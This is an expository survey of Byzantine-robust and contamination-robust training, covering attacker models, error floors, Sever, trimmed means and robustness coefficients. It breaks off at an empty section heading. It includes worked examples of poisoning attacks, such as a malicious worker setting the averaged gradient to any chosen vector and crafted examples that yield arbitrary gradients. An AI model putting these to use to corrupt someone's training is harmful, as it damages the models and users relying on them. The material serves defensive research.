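# Byzantine Workers and Contaminated Training Examples: Two Models of an Attacker in Machine Learning

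## What does each model let the attacker do?

Machine-learning models get their behaviour from training examples, and anyone who can tamper with the training can change that behaviour. Researchers have studied two kinds of attacker. The first controls some of the machines that carry out the training, which computer scientists call Byzantine workers. The second controls no machines but corrupts a small fraction of the training examples, an idea that grew out of 1960s statistical work on bad measurements. Both lines of work have produced theorems showing that training still reaches an acceptable result if the attacker corrupts no more than a certain share of the machines or examples. The protection such a theorem offers depends on what its model lets the attacker do.

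### Training on one machine and on many

Training adjusts a long list of numbers, the model's parameters θ, to make a loss function small on average. The loss measures the model's error on one example, and its gradient is the direction in which a change of parameters raises that error fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks an example or a small batch at random, computes the gradient there, and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

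θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − γ·gₜ

Here gₜ is the gradient at step t and γ is the step size. The gradient from a single example only roughly estimates the average gradient over all the data, but the errors largely cancel over many steps.

Large training runs divide this work among workers. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard arrangement, in which a central server holds the model and n workers hold m training examples each. In every round, the server sends θₜ to all the workers. Each worker computes a gradient on its own data and sends it back, and the server updates the model using the average of the n gradients.

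Honest workers' gradients differ for two reasons. The first is gradient noise, σ², which is the variance of the gradient across examples within a worker's data. A worker can reduce its effect by averaging over a larger batch. The second is heterogeneity, ζ², which is the mean squared distance between the honest workers' average gradients and their common mean. Larger batches don't reduce ζ², since it comes from workers holding different data, as hospitals with different patients would. Both make it harder for the server to tell a malicious gradient from an unusual honest one.

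What should training achieve? If the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, going downhill leads to the global minimum. The loss of a neural network is nonconvex, and there, as Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization*, point out, finding even an approximate global minimum is intractable in general. So is testing whether a given point is a local minimum. Theorists therefore aim for an approximate stationary point, a set of parameters at which the gradient of the true loss F is small:

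‖∇F(θ)‖ ≤ τ

for some tolerance τ. No small move from such a point lowers the loss quickly. It may still be a poor minimum or a saddle.

SGD reaches such a point after a number of gradient computations proportional to ΔLσ²/τ⁴, where Δ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible one and L limits how fast the gradient can change. Halving τ therefore takes sixteen times as many gradient computations. Arjevani and colleagues proved that no method working from noisy gradients under the same assumptions can improve on this by more than a constant factor. An attacker can also keep τ above some floor, no matter how much computation is used.

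A small gradient also concerns average error, so it is relevant to untargeted attacks, which are meant to raise that average, but hardly relevant to targeted attacks such as backdoors. Targeted attacks change the model's behaviour on chosen inputs and can leave the average almost unchanged.

### Attackers who control a worker

The word "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). In the paper, generals surrounding a city must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. Loyal generals follow the agreed procedure, while the traitors "may do anything they wish". A traitor can, for example, tell one general to attack and another to retreat. Because of this, when messages are unsigned, the loyal generals can be sure of agreement only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total.

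*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) applies the idea to SGD. Of the n workers, f are Byzantine. An honest worker sends an unbiased estimate of the gradient, while a Byzantine worker can send any vector in any round. Byzantine workers know the server's rule for combining the gradients, see the vectors that the others propose, and can act together. Sending nothing gains them little, since the server treats a missing message as a zero vector.

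The server in this model is reliable, and each worker sends it one message per round. Byzantine workers therefore cannot send different messages to different parties, and the threshold for the fraction of Byzantine workers rises from a third to a half. When f ≥ n/2, the server cannot tell which workers to believe, and the error can be arbitrarily large.

A Byzantine worker need not be malicious. The conference version of the same work, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), lists software bugs, network asynchrony and biased local datasets as causes alongside attackers. The definition is attractive because it covers all of them by letting a Byzantine worker send an arbitrary vector.

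Plain averaging fails completely against one such worker. Suppose the attacker wants the server's average to equal some vector u. The last worker waits for the other gradients and sends

gₙ = n·u − (g₁ + … + gₙ₋₁).

An attacker who controls one of n workers and sees the honest gradients can make the average any vector u by sending n·u minus the sum of those gradients. Suppose there are ten workers and the model has one parameter. Nine honest workers send the gradient 1, and the attacker wants the average to be −1, which would make the server move in the direction that increases the loss. The attacker sends −19, so the sum is 9 − 19 = −10 and the average is −1. Blanchard and colleagues proved that the same attack works on every weighted sum with fixed non-zero weights, so giving some workers less weight does not help. An attacker who could not see the honest gradients could not make the average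 exactly u, but could still ruin it by sending an enormous value.

Byzantine workers can do more by colluding. A natural alternative to averaging is for the server to pick the proposed vector with the smallest total squared distance to the others. According to Blanchard and colleagues, this rule tolerates one Byzantine worker but not two. For example, suppose eight honest workers send 1 and two attackers send −98 and −10. The first attacker sends −98 only to pull the mean of all ten messages to −10, the value the second attacker sends. The total squared distance to the other messages is 8,712 from −10 and 9,922 from an honest worker's 1, so the server picks −10.

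Defences in this tradition replace the average with robust aggregation, a rule that outliers cannot move far. One example is the trimmed mean, which discards the extreme values in each coordinate. The attacker these defences assume has barely changed since 2017. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) judges a rule by its worst result over every possible set of n vectors and every possible choice of the n − f that came from honest workers.

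### Attackers who control examples

Statisticians started from the data instead. *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023), which reviews the models in use, traces the earliest to Peter Huber's work of 1964. In Huber contamination each example comes from the true distribution D with probability 1 − ε and from a distribution Q of the attacker's choosing with probability ε, so that the data follow the mixture

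(1 − ε)·D + ε·Q.

The attacker may know D and the learning algorithm when choosing Q, but has no influence after that. The bad examples are drawn independently from Q, and their number is random. Among 10,000 examples with ε = 1%, the expected number of bad ones is 100, with a standard deviation of about ten and no hard cap.

Strong contamination removes those restraints. The definition in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) starts with a clean sample. The attacker inspects it, removes up to a fraction ε of the examples, and replaces them with arbitrary ones. Here ε is below one half, and the attacker can never exceed it. Unlike Huber's attacker, this one can see the actual data and delete examples from it.

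Deleting examples can matter as much as inserting them. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a distribution in which one value, the mean, appears with probability ε and no other value repeats. With clean data, anyone can find the mean by looking for a value that appears twice. An attacker who can remove a fraction ε of the sample can delete the repeated values, so this method no longer works.

As with Byzantine workers, the corruption may be unintentional. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) lists two such causes: a curator's errors, and the ordinary case in which the data come from a distribution slightly different from the one the analyst assumed.

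A corrupted example reaches the model only through its gradient, so it might seem a weaker instrument than a vector of the attacker's own. Without limits on the data, it need not be. Take linear regression, which Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Sever*, use as their running example. The loss on an input x with label y is ½(w·x − y)², where w is the parameter vector, and its gradient is (w·x − y)·x. Choose any vector v, and set x = v and y = w·v − 1. The gradient is then

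(w·v − w·v + 1)·v = v.

So one example can produce any gradient. An attacker who knows the current w and the other gradients can use the earlier expression for gₙ to find the v that makes the average equal u.

The match holds only while the parameters stay at w. Once training moves them to w′, the same example has the gradient (1 + (w′ − w)·v)·v, which falls to zero when the model fits the poisoned label. To do lasting damage, the attacker needs a label that the model cannot fit without fitting the other examples worse. If every input is 1, least squares returns the mean label. If 9,999 examples have the label 1, adding one with the label −1,000,000 moves the fitted value from 1 to about −99.

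If no example can have a gradient longer than G, replacing a fraction ε of the examples moves the average gradient by at most 2εG, since each replacement removes a vector of length at most G and adds another. At ε = 1%, that is a fiftieth of G. This bound does not apply to a Byzantine worker, whose message need not be the gradient of any example.

Real data usually impose limits of this kind. In each image of the CIFAR10 dataset, an attacker can set 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, each between 0 and 255 (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024, *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*). The networks usually used have far more parameters than that, so the gradients that images can induce are a small part of those a Byzantine worker can send.

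### The worker with poisoned data

A third attacker falls between these two. The Byzantine model helped researchers prove basic results, but Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) remark in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that it has sometimes seemed unrealistic where the workers are mostly trustworthy machines. A company may well trust its computers but not the data that reach them.

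*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) compares Byzantine workers with poisoned ones. Its Byzantine workers see everything that passes between the honest workers and the server, and adapt to it. A poisoned worker runs the prescribed algorithm correctly, but the attacker writes all m of its training examples before training begins, knowing the distributions from which the honest workers draw their data. After that, the attacker can observe training but not intervene, and every message the poisoned worker sends is a true gradient of the loss on those examples.

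### Five differences, and which model contains which

The models differ in which unit the attacker corrupts, how much it may corrupt, what may reach the server, what the attacker knows, and when it may act.

| | Unit of corruption | Budget | What may be sent | What the attacker knows | When it may act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byzantine worker | A whole worker | f of n workers, f < n/2 | Any vector | Everything, including the honest messages of the current round | In every round |
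| Poisoned worker | A whole worker's dataset | f of n workers, f < n/2 | Correct gradients on m examples of the attacker's choice | The honest workers' data distributions | Once, before training |
| Strong contamination | Single examples, anywhere | At most a fraction ε of all examples | Gradients of arbitrary examples | The drawn sample, the true distribution and the algorithm | Once, after nature draws the data |
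| Huber contamination | Single examples, at random places | A fraction ε on average, with no cap | Gradients of independent draws from one distribution | The true distribution and the algorithm | Once, before nature draws the data |

Some work mixes these standard models. Bouaziz and colleagues let their attacker rewrite the poisoned images at every step of training, knowing the current parameters. Their attacker can therefore adapt during training, as a Byzantine worker can, but like a poisoner it can send only gradients computed from training examples.

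If one attacker can do everything that another can, a defence proved against the stronger attacker also works against the weaker one, and an impossibility result for the weaker attacker also holds for the stronger one.

Poisoned workers are a special case of Byzantine workers, because a Byzantine worker can make up a false dataset and then follow the algorithm faithfully. Huber contamination is nearly a special case of strong contamination, except that it does not cap the number of bad examples. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) shows that in a large sample this number stays so close to its average that a strong attacker with a budget of (1 + o(1))ε can imitate Huber's, except with negligible probability. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) describes an attacker between these two, which it calls oblivious. An oblivious attacker must choose which fraction to corrupt, and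 how, before seeing the sample, but need not make the bad points independent of one another. An attacker who sees the sample first is adaptive.

Strong contamination also covers poisoned workers when all honest workers draw from the same distribution. The poisoned workers hold f·m examples, a fraction f/n of the total, and a strong attacker with ε = f/n could replace exactly those examples.

Strong contamination is not a special case of the Byzantine model, because the bad examples can be spread across workers. Suppose 100 workers hold 1,000 examples each. An attacker who can corrupt 1% of the examples can corrupt all of one worker's data, or ten examples on every worker. In the second case no worker is clean. If a single bad example makes a worker count as corrupted, then 51 bad examples on 51 different workers, about 0.05% of the data, are enough to corrupt a majority. A theorem that assumes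 f < n/2 then gives no guarantee, even though each of those workers still holds 999 good examples.

The Byzantine model is not a special case of strong contamination either, because a Byzantine worker can send vectors that no example would produce, and can send different ones in each round.

The mismatch disappears if each worker holds a single example (m = 1). A contaminated example is then a poisoned worker, and strong contamination becomes a special case of the Byzantine model with f = εn. Bouaziz and colleagues use the term "gradient generation unit" for anything that supplies one message, whether a machine, a user account or a data point. Robust aggregation then also applies to a single computer, as long as the computer keeps the gradients of individual examples separate instead of summing them immediately.

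For larger m, Farhadkhani and colleagues combined both kinds of corruption in one model in 2024. The attacker writes the entire dataset of each of f workers and may also corrupt b of the m examples held by each other worker. The model reduces to the poisoned-worker model when b = 0, and to a single machine with a partly corrupted dataset when n = 1 and f = 0.

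## What can be guaranteed when a fraction of the examples is contaminated?

An analyst trains a model on one computer, using m examples of which an attacker has corrupted a fraction ε. The analyst may know ε but not which examples are corrupted. Some error is unavoidable, and collecting more data with the same fraction corrupted does not reduce it.

### An error that more data cannot remove

Training relies on averages of gradients, so the place to start is the estimation of an average. Suppose the clean data follow one of two distributions. Under P₀, every example equals 0. Under P₁, an example equals σ/√ε with probability ε and 0 otherwise. The mean of P₁ is ε·σ/√ε = σ√ε, and its variance is

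ε·(σ²/ε) − (σ√ε)² = σ²(1 − ε).

Both distributions have a variance of at most σ², but their means differ by σ√ε.

If the clean data follow P₀, a Huber attacker can give every bad example the value σ/√ε. Each example is then 0 with probability 1 − ε and σ/√ε with probability ε, which is exactly P₁. If the clean data follow P₁, the attacker can draw the bad examples from P₁ too, which leaves the distribution unchanged. The data have the same distribution in both cases, so any estimate is at least σ√ε/2 from the true mean in one of them.

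With σ = 1 and ε = 1%, the data might be zeros with about one 10 in every hundred examples. The true mean is 0 if the attacker added the 10s and 0.1 if they are genuine. An estimate of 0.05 is off by 0.05 in either case, and any other estimate has a larger error in one of them. With a million more examples we could estimate the share of 10s more precisely, but we still couldn't tell whether the attacker added them.

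The same lower bound applies to training. Suppose each example x has the loss ½(θ − x)², whose gradient is θ − x. The gradient of the true loss is θ minus the true mean, so for any θ the analyst chooses, that gradient is at least σ√ε/2 in absolute value in one of the two cases. No algorithm can therefore guarantee an approximate stationary point with a tolerance τ below σ√ε/2. For models with many parameters, σ² will stand for the largest variance of the clean examples' gradients along any single direction.

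Because the floor is proportional to the square root of the contaminated fraction, the analyst has to reduce the contamination by a factor of a hundred to lower the floor by a factor of ten.

P₁ is an extreme example because it puts 1% of the clean data ten standard deviations from the rest. If the analyst can rule out such data, the floor on the error is lower. In *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026) assume that the clean data has bounded p-th moments, which limits how often extreme values occur. The corruption error is then proportional to ε^(1−1/p), which is the √ε above when p = 2. With ε = 1%, this factor is about 0.03 for p = 4, compared with 0.1 for p = 2.

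### Limits on classification

Learning theorists had proved limits of this kind decades earlier for classification, where the error is the probability of a wrong label. In the malicious-noise model, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985, the attacker gets to replace each example independently with probability ε. In 1993 Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that a learner who must cope with every distribution of inputs cannot guarantee an error below

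ε/(1 − ε),

however many examples or however much computing time the learner has.

A simplified version of their argument uses one input u, which turns up with probability a and whose label the learner does not know. The attacker presents u with the wrong label at every opportunity. The learner then sees u with the right label with probability (1 − ε)a and with the wrong label with probability ε. These two probabilities are equal when a = ε/(1 − ε), and the learner can then only guess. A wrong guess gives an error of a, which is 1.01% when ε = 1%. An analyst who wants at most 10% error therefore needs the attacker to control less than one example in eleven.

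*PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999) gives the attacker more power by letting it see the whole sample before choosing which examples to corrupt, much as in strong contamination. This raises the floor on the error to 2ε. Suppose u appears with probability 2ε. The attacker can flip the label on half of u's appearances, which uses up its whole budget. The learner again sees both labels equally often, and a wrong guess gives an error of 2ε, or 2% when ε = 1%. A malicious attacker cannot do this, because the 1% of examples it may replace are chosen at random and few of them are appearances of u.

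These floors assume that the learner commits to one label for each input. *Sample Efficient Strategies for Learning in the Presence of Noise* (1999) showed that the malicious-noise floor falls by half if the learner may randomize its predictions. An algorithm that reaches this lower floor has existed since April 2026.

When a fraction ε of the examples is contaminated, the unavoidable error is near ε for classification and near √ε for gradients. The bounds differ because a wrong label adds at most one mistake, while a single clean gradient can be as large as σ/√ε without exceeding the variance limit.

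A learner with unlimited computing time can reach the floor by trying every function in the class and keeping the one that disagrees with the fewest examples, which gives an error proportional to ε under both kinds of noise. In practice, that search usually takes far too long. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of noise for algorithms that must run in reasonable time. If the algorithm must work for every distribution of inputs, nasty noise is no harder than malicious noise. If the distribution is fixed and known, nasty noise can be much harder. Assuming standard cryptography is sound, for any factor r there are problems that a fast algorithm learns well under malicious noise at some rate η, while no fast algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r.

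### How Sever finds the outliers

Sever, which Diakonikolas and colleagues published in 2019, is the best-known fast method for gradient-based training on contaminated examples. It handles a problem that simpler filters cannot handle in high dimensions.

Discarding examples with unusually long gradients does not stop an attacker from moving the average well beyond the floor σ√ε. Suppose the model has d = 10,000 parameters and clean gradients have standard deviation σ in each direction. A typical clean gradient then differs from the average by about σ√d = 100σ. The attacker can give 1% of the examples gradients of that same length, all pointing the same way. The filter keeps these examples, and together they move the average by 0.01 × 100σ = σ, ten times the floor. This shift grows in proportion to √d. However, the attack also raises the variance along the attacker's chosen direction to about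 0.01 × (100σ)² = 100σ², compared with σ² for clean data.

Sever looks for that trace:

1. Train on the current examples until the average gradient is close to zero.
2. At the resulting parameters, compute the gradient of each example and subtract the average.
3. Stack these gradients in a matrix with one row per example and one column per parameter. Find its top singular vector v, the direction along which the gradients vary most.
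4. Score each example by the square of its gradient's component along v.
5. If the scores are no higher than clean data would explain, stop and return the model. Otherwise draw a threshold at random between zero and the highest score, discard every example at or above it, and go back to step 1.

Why does a low variance in step 5 mean that the model is safe? Suppose 1% of the examples are bad and training has brought the average gradient to zero. If the clean examples have an average gradient of length g, the bad ones must average 99g in the opposite direction to cancel it. The mean squared component along that direction is then at least

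0.99·g² + 0.01·(99g)² = 99g².

For example, if no direction has a variance above 2σ², then 99g² ≤ 2σ² and g is at most 0.14σ. So bad examples that cancel a large clean gradient must produce a large variance. For a general small ε, the same calculation bounds g by a constant times σ√ε, which matches the floor except for the constant.

The random threshold makes an example's chance of removal proportional to its score. When the filter removes anything, the bad examples account for at least half of the total score, so on average it discards at least as many bad examples as good ones. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 9/10, Sever discards no more than a fraction 11ε of the data. At ε = 1%, that could be 11% of the examples, most of them clean. Their proof also needs two-thirds of the data to remain, which this bound ensures only when ε is below about 3%.

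### The theorem and what it assumes

Suppose that the training procedure in step 1 reaches a point where the average gradient is at most γ. With probability at least 9/10, Sever then returns a point at which the gradient of the true loss is at most

γ + O(σ√ε).

The guarantee does not require a convex loss, and the number of parameters does not appear in the bound. The guarantee is stronger for convex losses, because a small gradient then implies a loss close to the minimum.

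The theorem has two main conditions, and at every θ that training might reach, both must hold for the same fixed set of clean examples. Their gradients must have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, and the average of those gradients must lie within σ√ε of the gradient of the true loss. Diakonikolas and colleagues acknowledge that real data often have a few directions of large variance and many of small variance. Since σ² must be at least as large as the largest variance, a few noisy directions can weaken the guarantee for the whole model.

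The number of parameters comes back through the amount of data. With too few examples, the average over clean data is not close to the true gradient. Let B be the furthest that any clean example's gradient can lie from the true one. According to Gao, Lowy and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Sever's original proof contained an error that understated the number of examples required. Their corrected number, leaving out constants and logarithms, is

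dB²/(εσ²) + dB⁴/σ⁴.

If B = 10σ and ε = 1%, each of the two terms is 10,000 examples per parameter. If B = 100σ, the second term rises to 100 million.

### Spam and drug design

Diakonikolas and colleagues also tested Sever on real data. For spam detection, they trained a linear classifier (a support vector machine) on 4,137 emails from the Enron corporation, with 5,116 features. They added outliers equal to 1% of the data and compared Sever with six alternatives, including no defence and filters based on the loss or the length of the gradient. Across all the attacks they tried, the worst test error was 7.34% for Sever and between 13.43% and 20.48% for the alternatives. On clean data the error was 3%.

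With 3% outliers, Sever's worst error rose to 13.53%. Most of the 48 attacks still did little, but six raised the error much more than the rest. After the first round of training, some of the outliers in these six attacks were on the correct side of the classifier, where the loss is flat and the gradient is zero, so Sever gave them a score of zero. Once Sever had removed the other outliers, the classifier shifted and these outliers became misclassified. A third round of filtering caught them and brought the error on all six attacks down to 7.4% or less.

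The drug-design task was to predict protein activity from 410 features by linear regression, with 3,084 training examples. The attack pushed the model towards predicting zero for everything. With 10% outliers, Sever had a mean squared error of 1.42, while the alternatives ranged from 1.51 to 2.33. The error on clean data was 1.23. Most of the alternatives did worse than using no filter because they removed good examples, which gave the remaining outliers more influence.

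These are good results for 2019, but the theorem does not explain them. In the experiments, Sever removed a fixed share of the examples, those with the highest scores, in each of a fixed number of rounds, without the random threshold or the stopping rule. The attacker could add examples but not delete any. The theory requires at least d/ε examples, about 500,000 for the spam task, where Sever had 4,137. Both models were linear, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work on a neural network.

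### Better rates for convex losses

The theory has improved most for convex losses. In December 2024 Gao and colleagues found the best possible rate, up to logarithms. When training takes place in a region of diameter R, the loss exceeds its minimum by about

Rσ√ε + Rσ√(d/m).

The factor R appears because an error of σ√ε in the gradient can cause an error of up to σ√ε in the estimated loss for every unit of distance. Only the second term shrinks with more data. The two terms are equal when m = d/ε, and beyond that the corruption term is larger. For a model with 1,000 parameters and 1% contamination, this happens at about 100,000 examples.

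Gao and colleagues need so few examples because they estimate the gradient robustly at every step, whereas Sever filters only after training has converged. They also round θ to the nearest point of a fine grid before estimating, so the conditions on the clean data have to hold only at the grid points. This removes the need for a limit B on individual examples. *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation* (2025) also uses robust gradient estimates, under Huber contamination and for strongly convex losses, whose curvature never falls below a fixed positive value.

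All of these methods contain a routine for estimating a mean, which Oliveira and colleagues improved in November 2026. Their algorithms gradually lower the weight of suspicious examples instead of deleting them, and compute one top eigenvector per step. They work whenever the trimming fraction, which is slightly more than ε, is below one third, and they can be run without knowing in advance how heavy the tails of the clean data are.

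These fast algorithms reach the lower error floor, ε^(1−1/p), if the analyst knows how the clean data vary in each direction, or if the variation is the same in all directions. Otherwise their error is still proportional to √ε, even for data with light tails. Earlier lower bounds suggest that fast algorithms may be unable to do better with fewer than about d² examples. If so, part of the remaining gap is due to the requirement that the algorithm run quickly.

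### From stationary points to minima

For a nonconvex loss, the gradient may be small only because training has reached a saddle, a point from which the loss still falls in some direction. To exclude saddles, theorists ask for a second-order stationary point, where the gradient is small and the loss does not curve strongly downward in any direction. This means that the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has no eigenvalue far below zero. In several well-studied nonconvex problems, such as filling in the missing entries of a low-rank matrix, every exact second-order stationary point is a global minimum.

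*Robust Second-Order Nonconvex Optimization and Its Application to Low Rank Matrix Sensing* (Li, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2024) proved the first guarantee of this kind under strong contamination whose accuracy does not depend on the dimension. The method estimates both the gradient and the Hessian robustly at each step. The gradient's norm ends up at most O(σ√ε), and no eigenvalue of the Hessian is below −O(σ_H√ε), where σ_H measures how much the Hessian varies between clean examples. The guarantee requires training to stay within a bounded region.

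The method needs about d²/ε examples because the Hessian has d² entries. For 1,000 parameters and 1% contamination, that is 100 million examples, a thousand times the number in the convex case. An earlier method estimated only the gradient and needed far fewer examples, but its error in the curvature grew as (εd)^(1/5). Li and colleagues proved a lower bound for algorithms that use the data only through averages, which suggests that no fast algorithm can avoid the d² factor.

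Matrix sensing is one application of the method. The task is to recover a low-rank matrix from linear measurements, and the attacker can corrupt both the measurements and the description of what was measured. If the clean measurements contain no noise, the method recovers the matrix exactly. This is possible because the floor is proportional to σ, and σ shrinks towards zero as θ approaches the true matrix and the gradients from the clean examples become more alike. However, the fraction of bad examples must be small, and the permitted fraction falls with the cube of the matrix's rank.

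### The cost of filtering in a large network

For a billion parameters and a million examples, Sever's matrix of gradients holds 10¹⁵ numbers, or four petabytes at four bytes each. Ordinary training keeps only the sum of the gradients, which takes four gigabytes.

The analyst can find v without storing the matrix by starting from a random direction and repeatedly improving it. Each improvement requires computing every example's gradient component along the current v, then summing all the gradients weighted by those components, which takes roughly two passes through the data. If the model trains on a single pass, one improvement takes about as much computation as two training runs, and finding v may take many improvements. Sever then retrains after each round of filtering, and the experiments used two to four rounds. Sever also needs a fixed dataset to return to, which a stream of new examples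 does not provide.

Estimating the gradient robustly at every step, as Gao and colleagues do, would be still more demanding if each step used the whole dataset. Even with batches of 1,000 examples, storing the separate gradients would take four terabytes per step. When corruption affects whole batches, storing one averaged gradient per batch is enough, and averaging also reduces σ. Filtering only on the last layer's gradients also saves memory, but it bounds the error in that layer's gradient alone.

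Even with unlimited computing power, the theorems would not cover most large networks. With a billion parameters and 1% contamination, the optimal convex rate already requires 100 billion examples. With fewer examples than parameters, a network can often fit every training example, including the bad ones. All the gradients are then close to zero, so Sever finds no outliers.

The loss is a signal that takes less computation, since it needs only a forward pass through the network. Haddock, Ma and Rebrova (2026), in *Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent*, draw k examples at each step, keep those whose losses fall below a chosen quantile, and update on one of them at random. They prove that this converges to the clean solution when the losses are convex and some θ fits all the clean examples perfectly. Their main theorem requires k to be more than twice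 the number of bad examples in the whole dataset. For a million examples with 1% contamination, that means computing over 20,000 losses for every update. A second result covers smaller k and depends on how often the method picks a bad example.

In their small experiments on regression and linear classification, a quantile near the fraction of clean data often worked best. But a low loss is weak evidence that an example is clean if the attacker designs bad examples to have a low loss. In 2019, Diakonikolas and colleagues tested such an attack on synthetic data against a filter that removed high-loss examples after training. With 1.5% outliers, the loss filter's error was above 30%, while Sever's error stayed close to the 5.8% of the model trained on clean data.

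## What can be guaranteed when a fraction of the workers is Byzantine?

Sever and its successors need the gradient of every example, but a server that trains with n workers receives only one vector from each worker per round. The server therefore has to evaluate each vector as a whole. Its guarantees depend on the number of Byzantine workers and on how much the honest workers' vectors differ.

The goal also changes, because minimising the average loss of all n workers makes no sense if some of them can invent their losses. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) argues that training should instead minimise the average loss of the honest workers. An approximate stationary point is then a model at which the gradient of this average is small.

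### Why half of the workers is the limit

Suppose ten workers train a model with one parameter. Five behave as if the best value for their data were 0, and the other five as if it were 1,000. If five workers can be Byzantine, either group could be Byzantine and posing as honest workers with different data. The server can choose 500, which is wrong by 500 in both cases, but the attacker could have chosen a million instead of 1,000, so no bound on the error is possible.

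Liu and colleagues proved that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee any accuracy when at least half the workers are Byzantine (f ≥ n/2). Choosing a group of workers by coin toss doesn't help much, since the server picks the wrong group half the time.

When four of ten workers are Byzantine, the six honest ones are a majority, and the server can follow them if their gradients agree closely. If the honest gradients differ, the server may be unable to tell the Byzantine gradients from them. The guarantees for f < n/2 Byzantine workers out of n therefore include a measure of how much the honest gradients differ.

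The limit assumes that the server can use only the workers' messages. *The search for an antidote to Byzantine attacks* (2026), an article from the university MBZUAI, describes Bant, a method that gives the server a small trusted dataset. The server gives more weight to workers whose gradients reduce the loss on that dataset, and the method needs only one reliable worker. With 60% of the workers computing gradients from flipped labels, Bant scored 0.956 on a measure where 1 is perfect, while the older method Zeno scored 0.014. But Bant depends on the trusted dataset, which somebody has to collect and protect.

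### The trimmed mean by hand

How far can a minority push the update? Take eight honest workers that send 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, so that their mean is 1, and two Byzantine workers that both send 100. The average of the ten messages is 20.8. The trimmed mean drops the two largest and the two smallest messages and averages the other six:

(0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 1.1 + 1.2 + 1.3)/6 = 1.083.

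Both 100s are removed, but so are 0.7 and 0.8, which had balanced the high honest values, so the result is slightly too high.

The attackers gain nothing by sending 100 instead of 1.3. If both send 1.3, the server drops two of the three 1.3s along with 0.7 and 0.8, and gets 1.083 again. No other pair of messages can push the result higher, and two very low messages push it down to 0.917. The error can't exceed 0.083 in either direction.

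That worst error depends on how widely the honest messages are spread. If they were spread ten times as widely around 1, from −2 to 4, the worst error would be 0.83.

### Scoring an aggregation rule

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, turned this observation into a definition that most later work uses. Let F be an aggregation rule, S any set of n − f workers, and x̄ the mean of their messages. The rule is (f, κ)-robust if, for every possible list of n messages and every such S,

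‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over the workers i in S).

The condition has to hold for every S because the server doesn't know which n − f workers are honest. The right-hand side is the robustness coefficient κ times the variance of the honest messages. In the example above, the squared error is 0.0069 and the honest variance is 0.035, so their ratio is about 0.2. The coefficient κ must be at least the largest such ratio over all possible inputs.

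No rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f). For example, when f = 2, eight workers might send 0 and two might send 1. If the eight are the honest ones, their variance is zero, so the rule must return exactly 0. But the two that sent 1 could also be honest, along with six of those that sent 0. The honest mean is then 0.25 and the honest variance 0.1875. The rule still returns 0 because it receives the same values, so its squared error is 0.0625, a third of the variance, which matches f/(n − 2f) = 2/6. With four Byzantine workers out of ten, the lower bound is 2, and with 49 out of 100 it is 24.5.

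For the trimmed mean, Allouah and colleagues proved a coefficient of

6 · f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)),

or about 2.7 with two Byzantine workers out of ten. This is eight times the limit, but it shrinks in the same way as f/n falls.

Other popular rules, such as the median of each coordinate, lack this property. Suppose 100 honest workers split evenly between −1 and 1, and a single Byzantine worker sends 1. The median is then 1, although the honest mean is 0 and the honest variance is 1. The coefficient is therefore at least 1, however small the Byzantine fraction. The trimmed mean of the same messages is about 0.01. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the messages, fails in the same way as the coordinate-wise median. So does Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues in 2017, which picks the message closest to its nearest neighbours.

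Centred clipping shortens any message that lies further than a radius r from a reference point, and then averages. If the server fixes r in advance, this rule has no finite coefficient. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) gives an example. If every honest worker sends 0 and every Byzantine worker sends r/2, the server shortens nothing and returns f·r/(2n). The honest variance is zero, so no multiple of it bounds this error.

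The definition is lenient in that it adds up the variance over all the coordinates. If each of 10,000 independent coordinates has variance 1, the total is 10,000, although the variance in any single direction is at most 1. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) shows that if we know only that the honest messages have a variance of at most s² in every direction, the error of the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean can reach about s√(fd/n), where d is the number of parameters. For 10,000 parameters, this is a hundred times the floor of about s√(f/n) known from contaminated examples.

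The stricter definition that Boudou and colleagues use in 2026 compares the error only with the largest variance in any one direction. A rule whose coefficient is of order f/n under this definition has the best possible optimisation error, up to a constant. One such rule, SMEA, averages the set of n − f messages whose largest directional variance is smallest. A direct search for that set tries every subset of that size, which means 2,380 subsets with 4 Byzantine workers out of 17 and about 17 trillion with 10 out of 100.

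### Rates for identically distributed data

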